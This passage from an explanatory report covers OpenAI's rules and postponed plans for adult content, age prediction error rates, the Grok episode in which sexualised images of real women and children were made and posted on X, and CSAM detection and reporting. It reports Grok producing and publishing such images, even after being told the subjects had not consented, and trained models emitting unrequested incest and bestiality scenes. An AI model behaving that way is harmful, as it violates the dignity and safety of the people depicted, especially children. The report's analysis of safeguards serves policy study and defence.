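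The models are stricter than the policy. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells them not to generate erotica except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where it is appropriate. In one example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write about the sexual tension but leave out the explicit details. Asking for a story is evidently not enough to qualify for the artistic exception, but the example doesn't show what else is needed.

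In the Model Spec, "prohibited" means content that a model must never produce in any context. Erotica belongs to a milder class called sensitive content, which models should still avoid by default. A February 2025 update caused a misunderstanding by stating that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quotes this line as a relaxation of the rules.

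The Model Spec ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override a "root" rule. The erotica rule is one level down, at "system", so OpenAI can change it for a particular product or group of users, but developers and users can't. OpenAI could therefore offer an adult mode without rewriting the rules, by sending its model a message that the user is an adult and may have erotica. A developer who puts the same message in an application's instructions shouldn't get the same result.

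An exception also helps the publisher from the section on built-in filters. Models should carry out limited requests to translate, paraphrase or correct text that the user supplies, even if they wouldn't write such text themselves. An editor can therefore paste in an explicit scene and ask for better grammar. Asking for a longer or more passionate version would probably fail, because the model isn't supposed to add new explicit material.

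Models don't always follow the Model Spec. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with it 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover the whole document, so compliance with the erotica rule could be better or worse. Users do notice the gap between the texts. One wrote a forum post called *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* after ChatGPT said it would never allow explicit content, although OpenAI's chief executive had just promised it. (A model is a poor source on its maker's plans.)

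### The promise and the postponements

After OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode". OpenAI wrote that it was exploring how to offer one in ChatGPT and the API, before it promised an adult mode.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". Altman hadn't warned the staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on well-being hours before the announcement.

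OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025. It then moved the date to the first quarter of 2026, and in early March postponed the launch again to work on other products. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

The two newspapers' sources gave several other reasons:

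- In January the advisers had unanimously opposed the plan. One warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.
- OpenAI's age prediction system was treating too many minors as adults.
- Engineers struggled to make models write explicit text after training them to avoid it. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out.
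- Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. The Next Web suggests the investors may have been decisive, but the technical problems alone would have justified a delay. The planned first version was limited to text, with no erotic images, voice or video.

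The adult mode still hadn't launched in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had neither set a date nor cancelled the project, and that ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit content. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers and other matters, not erotica. OpenAI's November help page on age explains how adults can remove the protections for teenagers, but describes no further options for adults.

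### Guessing and checking ages

OpenAI uses two methods to tell adults from minors. Age prediction guesses from behaviour, while age verification checks a face or a document.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals, including the user's stated age, the account's age and the times of day the user is active. The system also uses the general topics of conversation. If it estimates that the user may be under 18, or if its estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies extra protections, such as limits on sexual and romantic role-play.

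An adult who ends up with these protections can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. In January OpenAI promised that wrongly classified adults would "always" have a simple way to confirm their age, but the November help page says that availability varies by account.

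Neither of these documents gives an error rate. The Decoder reports that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would be treated as adults.

The effect on adults depends on two numbers that aren't public. If 800 million adults used ChatGPT each week and the system took 5% of them for minors, the result would be:

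| | Treated as under 18 | Treated as adult | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 18 | 88 million | 12 million | 100 million |
| 18 or over | 40 million | 760 million | 800 million |
| Total | 128 million | 772 million | 900 million |

Fewer than 2% of the accounts treated as adult would belong to minors, but that is still 12 million people. Almost a third of the users in the teenage version would be adults. A stricter threshold that halved the first error and doubled the second would keep another 6 million minors out of the adult version but put another 40 million adults in the teenage one. Some adults already complain about being put in the teenage version, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that they see verification as an invasion of privacy.

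The Next Web reports a different error rate, about 10%, and takes it to mean that one user in ten could be misclassified. If that rate covers users of all ages, most of the errors would involve adults, so it isn't a direct substitute for the 12%.

These errors would matter much less if every user had to pass Persona's check before getting erotica. Altman's promise of erotica for "verified adults" suggested such a requirement, but The Next Web describes a system based on prediction instead of hard identity checks. A strict check would also have problems, because a selfie can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and many adults would rather not show their passport to read erotica.

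Teenagers whom OpenAI classifies correctly may not be well protected either. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began automatically enrolling young users in a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's Stricter Teen Mode Starts Rolling Out Today*). Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested it and called it unsafe (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The organisation's Robbie Torney said it behaved much like the previous version when it came to alerting parents, acting like a friend and doing homework. These results give reason to doubt that labelling an account correctly guarantees the right behaviour, though they don't concern erotica.

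### The case for access

Adults can legally read and write erotica in many countries, and a scene between fictional adults has no victim. Altman made this argument when critics objected to the adult mode, writing that "we are not the elected moral police of the world". He also expected erotica to increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder, but a commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong.

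The AI Dungeon figures show that people want erotica, and that a ban on sexual content would have affected almost a third of the stories in the sample. Novelists write about sex for the same reasons they write about murder, and Microsoft's filters already treat most fictional murders leniently.

Filters for erotica also catch text that isn't erotic. In sex education, the Model Spec counts it as a violation if a model refuses to explain what happens during intercourse, but a classifier in front of the model could still block the question. Sex workers are affected more directly, because the moderation endpoint's sexual category includes the promotion of sexual services. A developer who blocks everything in that category will block sex workers' advertising, and may also block advice on screening for dangerous clients.

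LGBT users also have reason to worry. Hartmann and colleagues found bias against LGBTQIA+ terms in hate scores. A sexual-content classifier could make a similar mistake and rate a kiss between two men as more explicit than one between a man and a woman, but that would need to be tested separately.

Refusing adults also sends some of them elsewhere, as it did NovelAI's early customers in 2021. The Next Web notes that smaller companies under less scrutiny already sell AI-generated adult content. A large provider with investigators and a child-safety team might well run a safer service than the ones people use instead.

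### The case for restriction

Minors are the most obvious reason for caution. With 100 million of them using ChatGPT each week, misclassifying even 1% as adults would affect a million. Most of those wouldn't look for erotica, but if one in ten did, 100,000 children and teenagers could get it. ChatGPT can also respond and adapt to them, unlike the erotic novels that bookshops sell and teenagers sometimes read.

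That difference also explains the worry about emotional dependence. OpenAI's staff warned of compulsive use and of chats replacing real relationships, and its advisers feared more serious harm. In March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths. In one of them, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times.

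These cases make the fear understandable, but they don't show that erotica would make dependence worse. OpenAI cited a lack of hard data when it paused the project, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). The concern also applies much more to a chatbot that plays a user's lover every night than to one that helps a novelist with a chapter, so a provider could restrict the first and allow the second.

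The evidence is stronger that a model trained to write about sex will also produce unacceptable material. In 2021, unsafe training data led Latitude's game, AI Dungeon, to produce forbidden scenes that players hadn't asked for. OpenAI's engineers had a similar problem about five years later with far better models. Cleaner training data would help, but a filter would still have to catch what got through. On a service that allows erotica, the filter couldn't treat explicit language as a warning sign. It would have to determine the characters' ages and whether they consent, sometimes from a detail many pages earlier.

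## Sexualised images of real people made with Grok

The scenes in AI Dungeon were fiction, but in December 2025 and January 2026 people used the chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures, which Grok then published on the social network X. Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, made and ran Grok and owned X. OpenAI could act against a toymaker or game studio that misused its models, but xAI provided Grok directly to people on X, so there was no outside developer to act against.

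### From release to restriction

Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and the account would publicly post the altered picture. The technology site 404 Media reported such requests in May 2025. In December, X added a feature that let users edit any picture on the site without the permission or knowledge of the person who posted it. Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage* (2026) dates the feature's release to 24 December, though other sources give 29 December.

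| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | Musk announces the editing feature |
| 28–31 December | Requests to undress women and girls take off |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 2 January 2026 | Musk responds to the trend with a laughing emoji; France and India demand action |
| 3 January | Musk warns that people who make illegal content with Grok will face consequences |
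| 8 January | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying users |
| 14 January | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, and blocks by country |
| 19 March | xAI limits Imagine, Grok's image generator, to paying users on the app and website |

xAI's acceptable use policy already forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation or exploitation of children. Grok's account nevertheless posted sexualised pictures of children, and of women drenched in fluid or holding sex toys. The policy had a gap too. A picture of an adult in a bikini isn't pornographic in the ordinary sense, so the best-known request arguably broke no rule until X announced a new one on 14 January.

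### How many images

Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture, and more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January. These counts come from Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for the New York Times. Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised:

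| Who | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Not reported | Sexually suggestive or nudified images | 6,700 an hour |

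The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. Its percentage, applied to all 4.4 million images, gives 1.8 million sexual images of women. The article links to OpenAI's moderation guide, so the second model was probably the moderation endpoint. That would help explain why the Times gave no figure for children, since the endpoint doesn't check pictures for sexual content involving minors.

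The CCDH, a British non-profit that studies online hate, took a random sample of 20,000 images made with Grok. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis found 12,995 images that met this definition, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period.

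The sampling error in that total is only about 30,000 images either way, but it is proportionally larger for images of children. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000, but a count that small is consistent with a total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition is a bigger source of uncertainty. A finished picture doesn't show whether the person exists, agreed to the edit or was already wearing a bikini in the original. The 3 million therefore include some images that harmed nobody, and the figure isn't an estimate of non-consensual images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, also uses the figure for children too loosely, writing of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. The CCDH's number is a central estimate, and some of the pictures may not meet the legal definition.

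AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of all the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but most of these weren't necessarily sexualised. Thirty showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

The estimates use different definitions but are of the same order of magnitude. The Times's figure works out at about 200,000 sexualised images a day, the CCDH's at about 270,000 and Oh's at about 160,000. Oh also found that Grok produced 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined.

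### What each restriction stopped

Conger and colleagues found that limiting requests to paying users greatly reduced the number of images. But subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in photos, and everyone else could still use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own app and website. A payment record makes an abuser easier to identify, but that protects people only if X acts against the abuser.

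The block of 14 January applied to subscribers too. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". In the following week the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but it still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. CBS News reported on 26 January that verified users could still undress people on X. In early February Reuters published a test in which Grok made sexualised images even after users told it the subjects hadn't consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeats this finding.

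X also promised to block pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such content is illegal. The next day, according to Harrison Dupré, journalists at Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that Grok's app and website still made photorealistic nudes of real people, including in Britain. Blocking by country is a weak remedy because users can hide their location with a VPN, and a picture made where it is legal can reach the victim's friends and colleagues anywhere.

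The January limits did not cover the places where Grok made its most graphic material. AI Forensics examined about 800 pieces of content recovered from the app and website and found that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. The sample wasn't random, so the percentage can't be applied to everything Grok made there. In June 2026, three months after xAI put Imagine behind a paywall, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

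X's announcement didn't mention xAI's API, and it is unclear whether the block applied to developers who used it.

### What the authorities did

Almost a year later, neither Britain's online safety regulator nor the European Commission has reached a finding. The table gives the latest step reported in each place.

| Place | First steps | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January; the data protection regulator opened its own on 3 February | Ofcom narrowed its case on 14 October and is still gathering evidence |
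| European Union | The Commission announced an investigation in late January | Still pending on 3 December |
| France | Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February | Musk missed a hearing on 20 April; prosecutors said the investigation could continue |
| Ireland | The data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February | Police had 244 investigations into Grok images by 3 March |
| United States | California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January; 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January | Victims and the city of Baltimore are suing xAI |
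| Canada | The privacy commissioner investigated | Found on 11 June that Grok had broken privacy law |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Restored access on 21 January |
| India | Gave X 72 hours on 2 January to report what it had done | No later step reported |
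| Japan | Asked X's local subsidiary on 9 January to improve | X hadn't replied a week later |

The Asian governments that blocked Grok got results fastest. Malaysia restored access after X said it had added safety measures, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools. The later tests give reason to doubt how well xAI kept these promises. Japan had less power, because its AI law has no penalties for misuse.

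Ofcom's investigation of X shows how hard it can be to regulate an AI provider through laws written for social media. The Online Safety Act covers X because users share content there. But Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom can therefore examine whether X dealt properly with illegal pictures on its site, but it can do little about xAI, which built the tool.

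Ofcom planned tests of X and Grok for February and March. It found that some accounts without age checks could still reach pornography on X, but this wasn't directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) now focuses on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to have the site blocked.

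The European case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok in those reports because Grok is either part of X or a system related to it. The argument seems right to me in substance, because Grok's account posted its pictures on X.

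The EU has fined X €120 million under the same law, but for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have that fine annulled. The Commission would probably face similar opposition if it penalised X over Grok.

In the United States, much of the pressure has come from lawsuits. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over fake images that included an edited photograph of her at 14. xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued in March because a Grok user had turned pictures of them into sexual abuse images. They want a court to stop Grok from producing more.

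### Laws that bear on the provider

The main US federal law on such images is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

The Act would have done little to prevent the events of January. The removal duty wasn't yet in force, and it applies only after a victim complains. The Act applies to publication, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a nude picture in Grok's app and keeps it. Its definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes most bikini pictures. It is for the courts to decide whether xAI "knowingly" publishes a picture when its automated account posts one.

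The EU has gone further by regulating the tool. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July to add a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that the ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

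The EU ban can apply to general-purpose models like Grok as well as to apps built to generate undressed images of people. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that a company also breaks the rule if it puts a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these measures. Britain plans its own ban, but Burton's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* reports doubts about whether it will cover multi-purpose systems like Grok.

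The European ban probably doesn't cover the simplest request, "put her in a bikini", either, because a bikini covers the intimate parts. It does cover the common follow-up request to make the bikini transparent. X's rule of 14 January, which mentions revealing clothing, is stricter as written. Canadian MPs amended a criminal bill this spring to include "nearly nude" images, which is closer to a description of the images made on X.

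Enforcement of the EU ban has barely begun. On the day after it took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the existing ones. The ban does fill a gap, though, because the Digital Services Act regulates X as a platform and would not apply in the same way to a separate app that makes images in private.

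### Commercial choice or technical difficulty

xAI's main defence is that users are responsible for what they make. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to create illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X added that it removes such material, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with the police. On 14 January Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero", and blamed any unexpected results on people who manipulate prompts, which xAI would fix as a bug. Musk also accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor X.

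The comparison with uploading is weak because X only hosts a picture that a user uploads, whereas here xAI's model made the picture and its account published it. The request "Put her in a bikini" also isn't a clever attack on the model. Musk's denial about minors covered only nudity, while the CCDH had counted sexualised images of children, whether naked or not. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted by Grok's account, but a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its maker knew.

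Lawfare argues that Musk should have taken the feature offline while xAI built better safeguards, instead of starting to charge for it. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X also stood to gain from the attention, which gave it a reason not to hurry. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. This doesn't prove that anyone at X wanted the abuse.

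Part of the problem is difficult because a classifier cannot determine from a photograph whether the person in it consented, and a swimwear shop or someone editing their own holiday pictures may have a good reason to ask for a bikini. Other companies' safeguards fail too. Wired reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make bikini deepfakes.

A provider doesn't have to detect consent if it is willing to refuse some harmless requests. When Reuters tried the same or very similar prompts on Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, all three refused. OpenAI's usage policy bans intimate images made without consent, and Microsoft changed its Designer image tool in 2024 after sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X. That episode had also shown X that such images could spread on its own site.

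Violations were also common enough for xAI to detect reliably. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of sexualised images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 41% of images are sexualised, as the Times estimated, about 98% of the flags are correct. Sexualised images of children made up about 0.5% of the total, so with the same error rates, 31% of the flags for them would be correct, and X would block roughly two other images for each correct block. Preventing such serious harm would justify those mistakes.

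X could also have let people edit only the photographs in their own posts. Most image services don't have this option, but X knew which account had posted each photograph. Someone could still have saved another person's picture and uploaded it again, but a stranger could no longer have made an image of a woman undressed just by typing a few words under her photograph.

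## Detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material

Some of the pictures of children that Grok posted may have been illegal even to possess. Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, so a provider can't freely collect examples to train a classifier or safely ask its own model to produce some as a test, as it could with other content that breaks its rules. In the United States, it must also report any CSAM it finds.

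### Known images and new ones

The older way to find CSAM is to look for copies of images already identified as CSAM. Software turns each picture into a hash, a short code that identifies it, and compares it with a list of hashes of known CSAM. Image matching uses perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the picture changes slightly, so a resized or compressed copy still matches. They differ from the hashes that OpenAI recommends for user identifiers, which change completely if one letter of an email address changes.

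Meta's PDQ software turns an image into 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half of these, while a picture and its resized copy may differ in only a few. The company using the software decides how many differences still count as a match. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures.

The main American hash list belongs to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that also runs the CyberTipline, the national hotline for reports of child sexual exploitation. Its analysts review a file at least three times before adding the file's hash to the list. NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than half of the images companies reported that year were duplicates, so hash matching is still very useful.

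Hash matching fails against newly generated images because their hashes aren't on any list yet. Even an edited photograph of a known victim may differ too much from the original to match. NCMEC keeps a hash list for AI-generated CSAM, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends to developers, but it catches only copies of images that someone has already found.

To detect abuse images that nobody has seen before, a provider needs a classifier, which estimates whether a picture shows abuse. Tech Policy Press describes two ways to build one. Some developers train on real abuse images, with help from organisations that may lawfully hold them. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. This avoids handling illegal material but can miss a picture if the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. It might also flag a parent's photograph of a baby in the bath.

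### OpenAI's image classifier

In October 2025 OpenAI was using a classifier from Thorn, an American child-protection non-profit, along with hash matching and blocklists, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). On 16 November 2026 it released its own image classifier, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC helped design the classifier and gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing.

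The classifier is free, but organisations have to apply. They must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a non-profit that makes safety software, offers a free program called Coop that can be used for both tasks, so a small company doesn't have to build its own system.

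The classifier also gives a separate signal when an image may be AI-generated. This could help investigators prioritize cases, because a photograph may show a child who is still being abused. But an AI-generated image may also depict a real child, so investigators can't set priorities from this signal alone.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images uploaded by users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an estimate that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flags N images, of which A are abusive, then

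- old precision = A / N
- new precision = A / (0.52 × N) ≈ 1.9 × old precision

Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive. The new one would flag 520, again with 200 of them abusive, so precision would rise from 20% to about 38%. Reviewers would look at 60% fewer harmless images (320 instead of 800), which would save them time and better protect the privacy of people who did nothing wrong.

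The estimate doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools missed. Each tool caught 80% of the abusive images if the uploads in this example contained 250, but only 10% if they contained 2,000. Someone would have to review a very large number of unflagged images to find out. The estimate also depends on the baseline, which may have been Thorn's classifier, although Newsroom America doesn't name it. The result may not hold for a dating app or a file-storage service, whose users may differ from the people who upload pictures to OpenAI.

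Three companies tested the classifier separately, and each measured something different:

- At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.
- At invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

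The first figure is a kind of precision, and the last is a kind of recall. The ban rate also depends on invideo AI's rules, so it is neither.

### Whose images the classifier misses

OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier, a document that explains how the developer built and tested it. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught only 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often as images of children in those groups.

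If real traffic resembles the test set, a provider that relies on this classifier will protect Black children less well. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement, but they also praise it for publishing the figures, since nobody can check whether competing classifiers do better. Co-author Camille François works at ROOST, of which OpenAI is a founding member. The praise still seems fair, because few companies volunteer figures that reflect so badly on them.

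The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. That is a large gap, because companies sent NCMEC 26.3 million videos in 2025, nearly as many as the 29.4 million images. An image classifier can't detect written scenes like those in AI Dungeon either.

### Why developers shouldn't use the ordinary endpoint

OpenAI's moderation endpoint cannot identify an image as CSAM, because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text and its general "sexual" category does not indicate age. A developer who screens uploads with it could therefore get a high "sexual" score for an abuse image, delete the image as ordinary pornography and never report it.

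Sending the image to the moderation endpoint also puts another copy of illegal material on OpenAI's servers, and the endpoint can't determine whether the image is CSAM. OpenAI therefore tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to it. Approved organisations can instead send suspicious images to the new classifier in a separate request. If a hash match or a reviewer has already identified an image as CSAM, the developer should report it and not send it to OpenAI.

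A photo-sharing site cannot know in advance which uploads are illegal, so it would do best to run hash matching first, then the CSAM classifier, and send only images that neither flags to the ordinary moderation endpoint.

### Warnings in ChatGPT

OpenAI used to take a simple approach to people who sought this material. Its child safety team reported all uploads and requests to NCMEC and immediately banned the accounts, according to an earlier statement from OpenAI. The tools it announced in November add milder steps for people who try to find CSAM through ChatGPT:

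1. A warning interrupts the conversation, explains the possible consequences and directs the user to help.
2. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Specialist support stays available during the pause.
3. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions and eventually to permanent closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

A warning may reach someone who has not yet offended and would stop if offered help. OpenAI took advice from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and from Joel Scanlan, a University of Tasmania researcher who had evaluated a trial of warning messages. A pause also does much less harm than a ban when the classifier wrongly flags someone, such as a survivor describing their own abuse.

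However, a determined offender can try again after the warning and may learn which wording triggers it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI still reports a first typed request, because Newsroom America mentions reports to the authorities only for repeated violations. But if a user uploads an abuse image, US law requires OpenAI to report it once the company becomes aware of it.

### What US law requires

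A federal statute, 18 USC 2258A, requires a company that becomes aware of suspected CSAM on its service to report it to the CyberTipline. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children for sexual acts. But the statute doesn't require a company to monitor its users or search their files, and using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary.

A company can follow the reporting rule without searching for child sexual abuse material, but it will then have little to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 reported anything in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the reports. ROOST argues that many of the others would like to do more but lack the tools. If so, free classifiers should lead some companies that have never sent reports to start.

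The law also leaves out anyone who runs an open-weight image model on a home computer. No provider sees those images, so none appear in the statistics unless the person shares them or the police find them.

### How to read the counts

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the last figure:

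| What companies and the public reported in 2025 | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Amazon's reports, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little detail to tell how | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text prompts | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
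| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

Fewer than one report in a hundred clearly concerned a user who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. Many people got the opposite impression. In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports, which the New York Times described as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the reports. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found the material by comparing its AI training data with hashes of known CSAM. Amazon said none of it was AI-generated.

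In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn partly blames the reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a newly generated image, an old photograph in its training data or a typed request that produced nothing. Pfefferkorn wants separate options for these. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, recommends distinguishing fully synthetic images from altered pictures of real children and from mixtures of the two, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

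OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. That was roughly 80 times as many as a year earlier, according to the trade publication MediaPost, which cites Wired. Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft have also made reports, but an NCMEC official told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful". That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's total and with the table above.

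An 80-fold rise in reports can come from more uploads and better detection, even if OpenAI's users are no more likely to seek CSAM. For example, reports would rise 80-fold if people uploaded ten times as many images, the share that were abusive stayed the same, and OpenAI went from detecting 10% of the abusive images to detecting 80%. The number of reports also differs from the number of offenders because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, and its total includes supplements to earlier reports.

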